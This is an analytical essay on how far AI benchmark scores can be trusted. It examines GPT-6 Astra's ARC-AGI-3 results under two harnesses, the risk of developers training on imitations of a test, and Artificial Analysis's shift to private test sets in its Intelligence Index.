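ARC Prize supports its policy with an experiment. Researchers built harnesses using only three public games, and ARC Prize then tested them on the whole public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. It solved all three of the original games with about as many actions as people take. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness.

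The harness seems to have carried over to one unseen game, TR87, where the model scored 97.1%, but not to another, BP35, where it scored 0%. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. ARC Prize concludes that such harnesses don't carry over from seen games to unseen ones, but two games can't show which outcome was more common. The experiment is better evidence for ARC Prize's other conclusion, that the model could read the grid and enter moves well enough that these were not what held it back.

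No rule about harnesses can stop a company from training a model specifically for the test. ARC Prize chooses the software around a model, but it can't inspect the model's training data. A company could train on thousands of imitation games, submit the result as an ordinary commercial model and comply with every condition of the test.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

By July 2026 the best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, at six settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

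| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what information the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter uses memory features OpenAI built for its own models. It passes the private reasoning on to the next request, in a form ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction, which replaces the earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary. Unlike the program that replays human moves, the adapter contains no solutions, rules or strategies for the games.

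In the last row of the table, the adapter raised the model's score from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model with reasoning set to "none" should have little private reasoning to lose. Either much of the difference comes from how the harnesses handle a long history, or the setting doesn't switch off reasoning completely.

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need many more actions than people even on games they could solve. It now thinks that once a leading model understands a game, it usually uses actions about as efficiently as a person. But the 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses.

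Astra's score of 99.9% means that it almost certainly finished every level of all 55 games, because missing the last level of a single six-level game would have lowered the score by about half a point. If the games were a random sample of what ARC Prize's designers might produce, and nobody at OpenAI could have prepared for them, the formula for hidden tasks would give an upper bound of about 5% on Astra's failure rate on further games of this sort. But people designed and selected the games, so they are only roughly a random sample, and outsiders can't check whether anyone at OpenAI could have prepared for them.

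### Does the score belong to the model or the software?

OpenAI had argued in July that the Standard harness understates what its models can do. Its researchers found that GPT-5.6 Sol worked out each game again after every move. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model lost its early observations as well as its reasoning. When the researchers retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI's models learn during training to build on their earlier reasoning, and its products preserve it, so a test that discards it measures the model under unusual conditions.

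Critics reply that the score is partly due to the software around the model. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on a technology news site, argues that an assembled system scored 99.9%, while OpenAI is selling a model. The article also objects to a comparison that spread widely after the launch, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The two scores appear side by side in a table in OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, but Sol's comes from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Another reason ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness is that it thinks a future AGI should be able to decide for itself what to write down.

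The critics are right about the comparison with Sol, and the Standard harness is the better way to rank models from different companies. But an assembled system can be generally intelligent just as a model alone can, and TNW accepts that any developer can use the same memory features. Those features would be just as useful for writing software or planning a trip, so using them isn't task-specific preparation. In its paper, ARC Prize expected the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside models. Its example is asking a model to reason step by step, which began as a technique outside the model and later became part of OpenAI's o1.

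Astra's result is strong even on the less favourable reading. It scored 62.7% on hidden games where the leading models in March scored below 1%.

### What targeting would look like

Astra's result would be weakened most if OpenAI had trained it on imitations of the games. OpenAI says in a footnote to its announcement that the two changed settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this applies only to the harness, not to the training.

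Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3, and his colleagues wrote in their paper that enough human guidance in a harness could raise the score on the benchmark "without improving performance on any other domain". If training on games that imitate the benchmark works the same way, a model that OpenAI had merely drilled on such games should be no better than its predecessor at anything else. The table compares the two models, using ARC Prize's Standard harness for the first row and OpenAI's own figures for the rest.

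| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific computing) | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench (office work) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (mathematics) | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 59.9% | 60.3% |

Astra improved greatly on several tests unrelated to games, so training on games can't explain all of its gains. It hardly improved on other tests. This pattern could come from a real gain in general ability, or from OpenAI preparing the model for several areas separately. OpenAI mentions "targeted training for professional environments" as one source of Astra's skill at office work. The ARC-AGI-3 gain was the largest in the table, but that alone doesn't show that OpenAI targeted the test, because scores can rise very quickly once a test becomes solvable.

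### What ARC Prize said in advance

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so it would be unfair to accuse the foundation of changing its standard when Astra succeeded.

The paper had already given one reason for the statement. The series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people, which is "definitionally a moving target", so ARC Prize always expected to need new versions. Each version can reveal an ability that machines lack, but a high score on it can't show that no gap remains. The paper also argued that the models of early 2026 could automate work in any field where they had enough knowledge and could get exact feedback on their answers. Games with clear levels and fixed rules provide the feedback, and a company could provide the knowledge by producing enough imitations of them. By this argument, a model could master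 ARC-AGI-3 and still do badly in a field where it lacked either the knowledge or the feedback.

After Astra's result, ARC Prize gave another reason why success on the games need not indicate general intelligence, which is that their scope is narrow. The same action always has the same effect, every game has a definite goal, and all the games use the same small grid, while real situations are often messy and open-ended. Co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize still described Astra as a step change in ability. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves.

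### Private questions in the Intelligence Index

Other testers have also turned to hidden tasks. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines several tests into a single score called the Intelligence Index. In September 2026 it doubled the weight of private material to 40%, saying it wanted to prevent companies from gaming the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In October it announced version 5, in which private test sets or held-out answers account for 60% of the weight in the final score (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

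Under version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters the public can download) widened from 3 points to 12. That open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters had not yet been released. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, attributes the change largely to private test questions, which it says removed points that models had gained by training for public ones.

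Privacy was not the only thing that changed. The methodology notes of Artificial Analysis give the weight of every test before and after.

| Test | Version 4.3 | Version 5 | Private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (new) | – | 15% | Yes |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (new) | – | 15% | No |
| AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| AA-Omniscience (revised) | 15% | 15% | Yes |
| CritPt (replaced by a harder set) | 10% | 10% | Yes |
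| Humanity's Last Exam (replaced by a refined set) | 10% | 10% | No |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 10% | No |
| GDP.pdf | 10% | 5% | No |
| Three tests that version 5 dropped | 25% | – | No |

The private share rose from 45% to 60% entirely because of FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change real software and graders decide whether the software's maintainers would accept the changes. No public test became private. Version 5 also added a public test with the same weight and replaced or revised three others.

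The public tests also produced the most striking gaps. On the refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, Kimi scored 37% and the index's leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 68%. The test has a weight of 10%, so this difference accounts for about 3 of the 12 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Kimi scored 34% and the best model 63%, which accounts for at most another 4.4 points. Kimi made up some of the difference by coming first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, also a public test. On the private FrontierCode 2.0, Kimi scored 25.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28%.

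Privacy explains only part of the change, and new tasks probably explain at least as much. Artificial Analysis changed the subjects, the difficulty and the secrecy at once, so nobody can work out from the totals exactly how much each contributed. Kimi's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives some support to the worry about public questions, because *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* had found signs that the same model knew hidden grading rules from Terminal-Bench.

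A new public test can also serve some of the purpose of a private one, since developers have had less time to practise on it. OpenAI tried this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws. Its models might have seen the older flaws in training, so it made a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39%, and Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder, but both models had looked much more capable on flaws they could have seen before.

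Developers can still prepare for the type of task in a private test. Artificial Analysis, for instance, publishes a sample of AA-Briefcase to show what its business projects are like, and developers can write more in the same style. Secrecy also makes mistakes in a test harder to find. OpenAI's engineers found the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read them.

Researchers could measure the effect of secrecy by splitting a new test at random, publishing one half and comparing each model's scores on the two halves over the following year. Since the halves would start equally hard, any faster rise on the published half would come from exposure. ARC-AGI-3 can't provide this comparison because ARC Prize deliberately made its public games easier than the hidden ones and different in kind.
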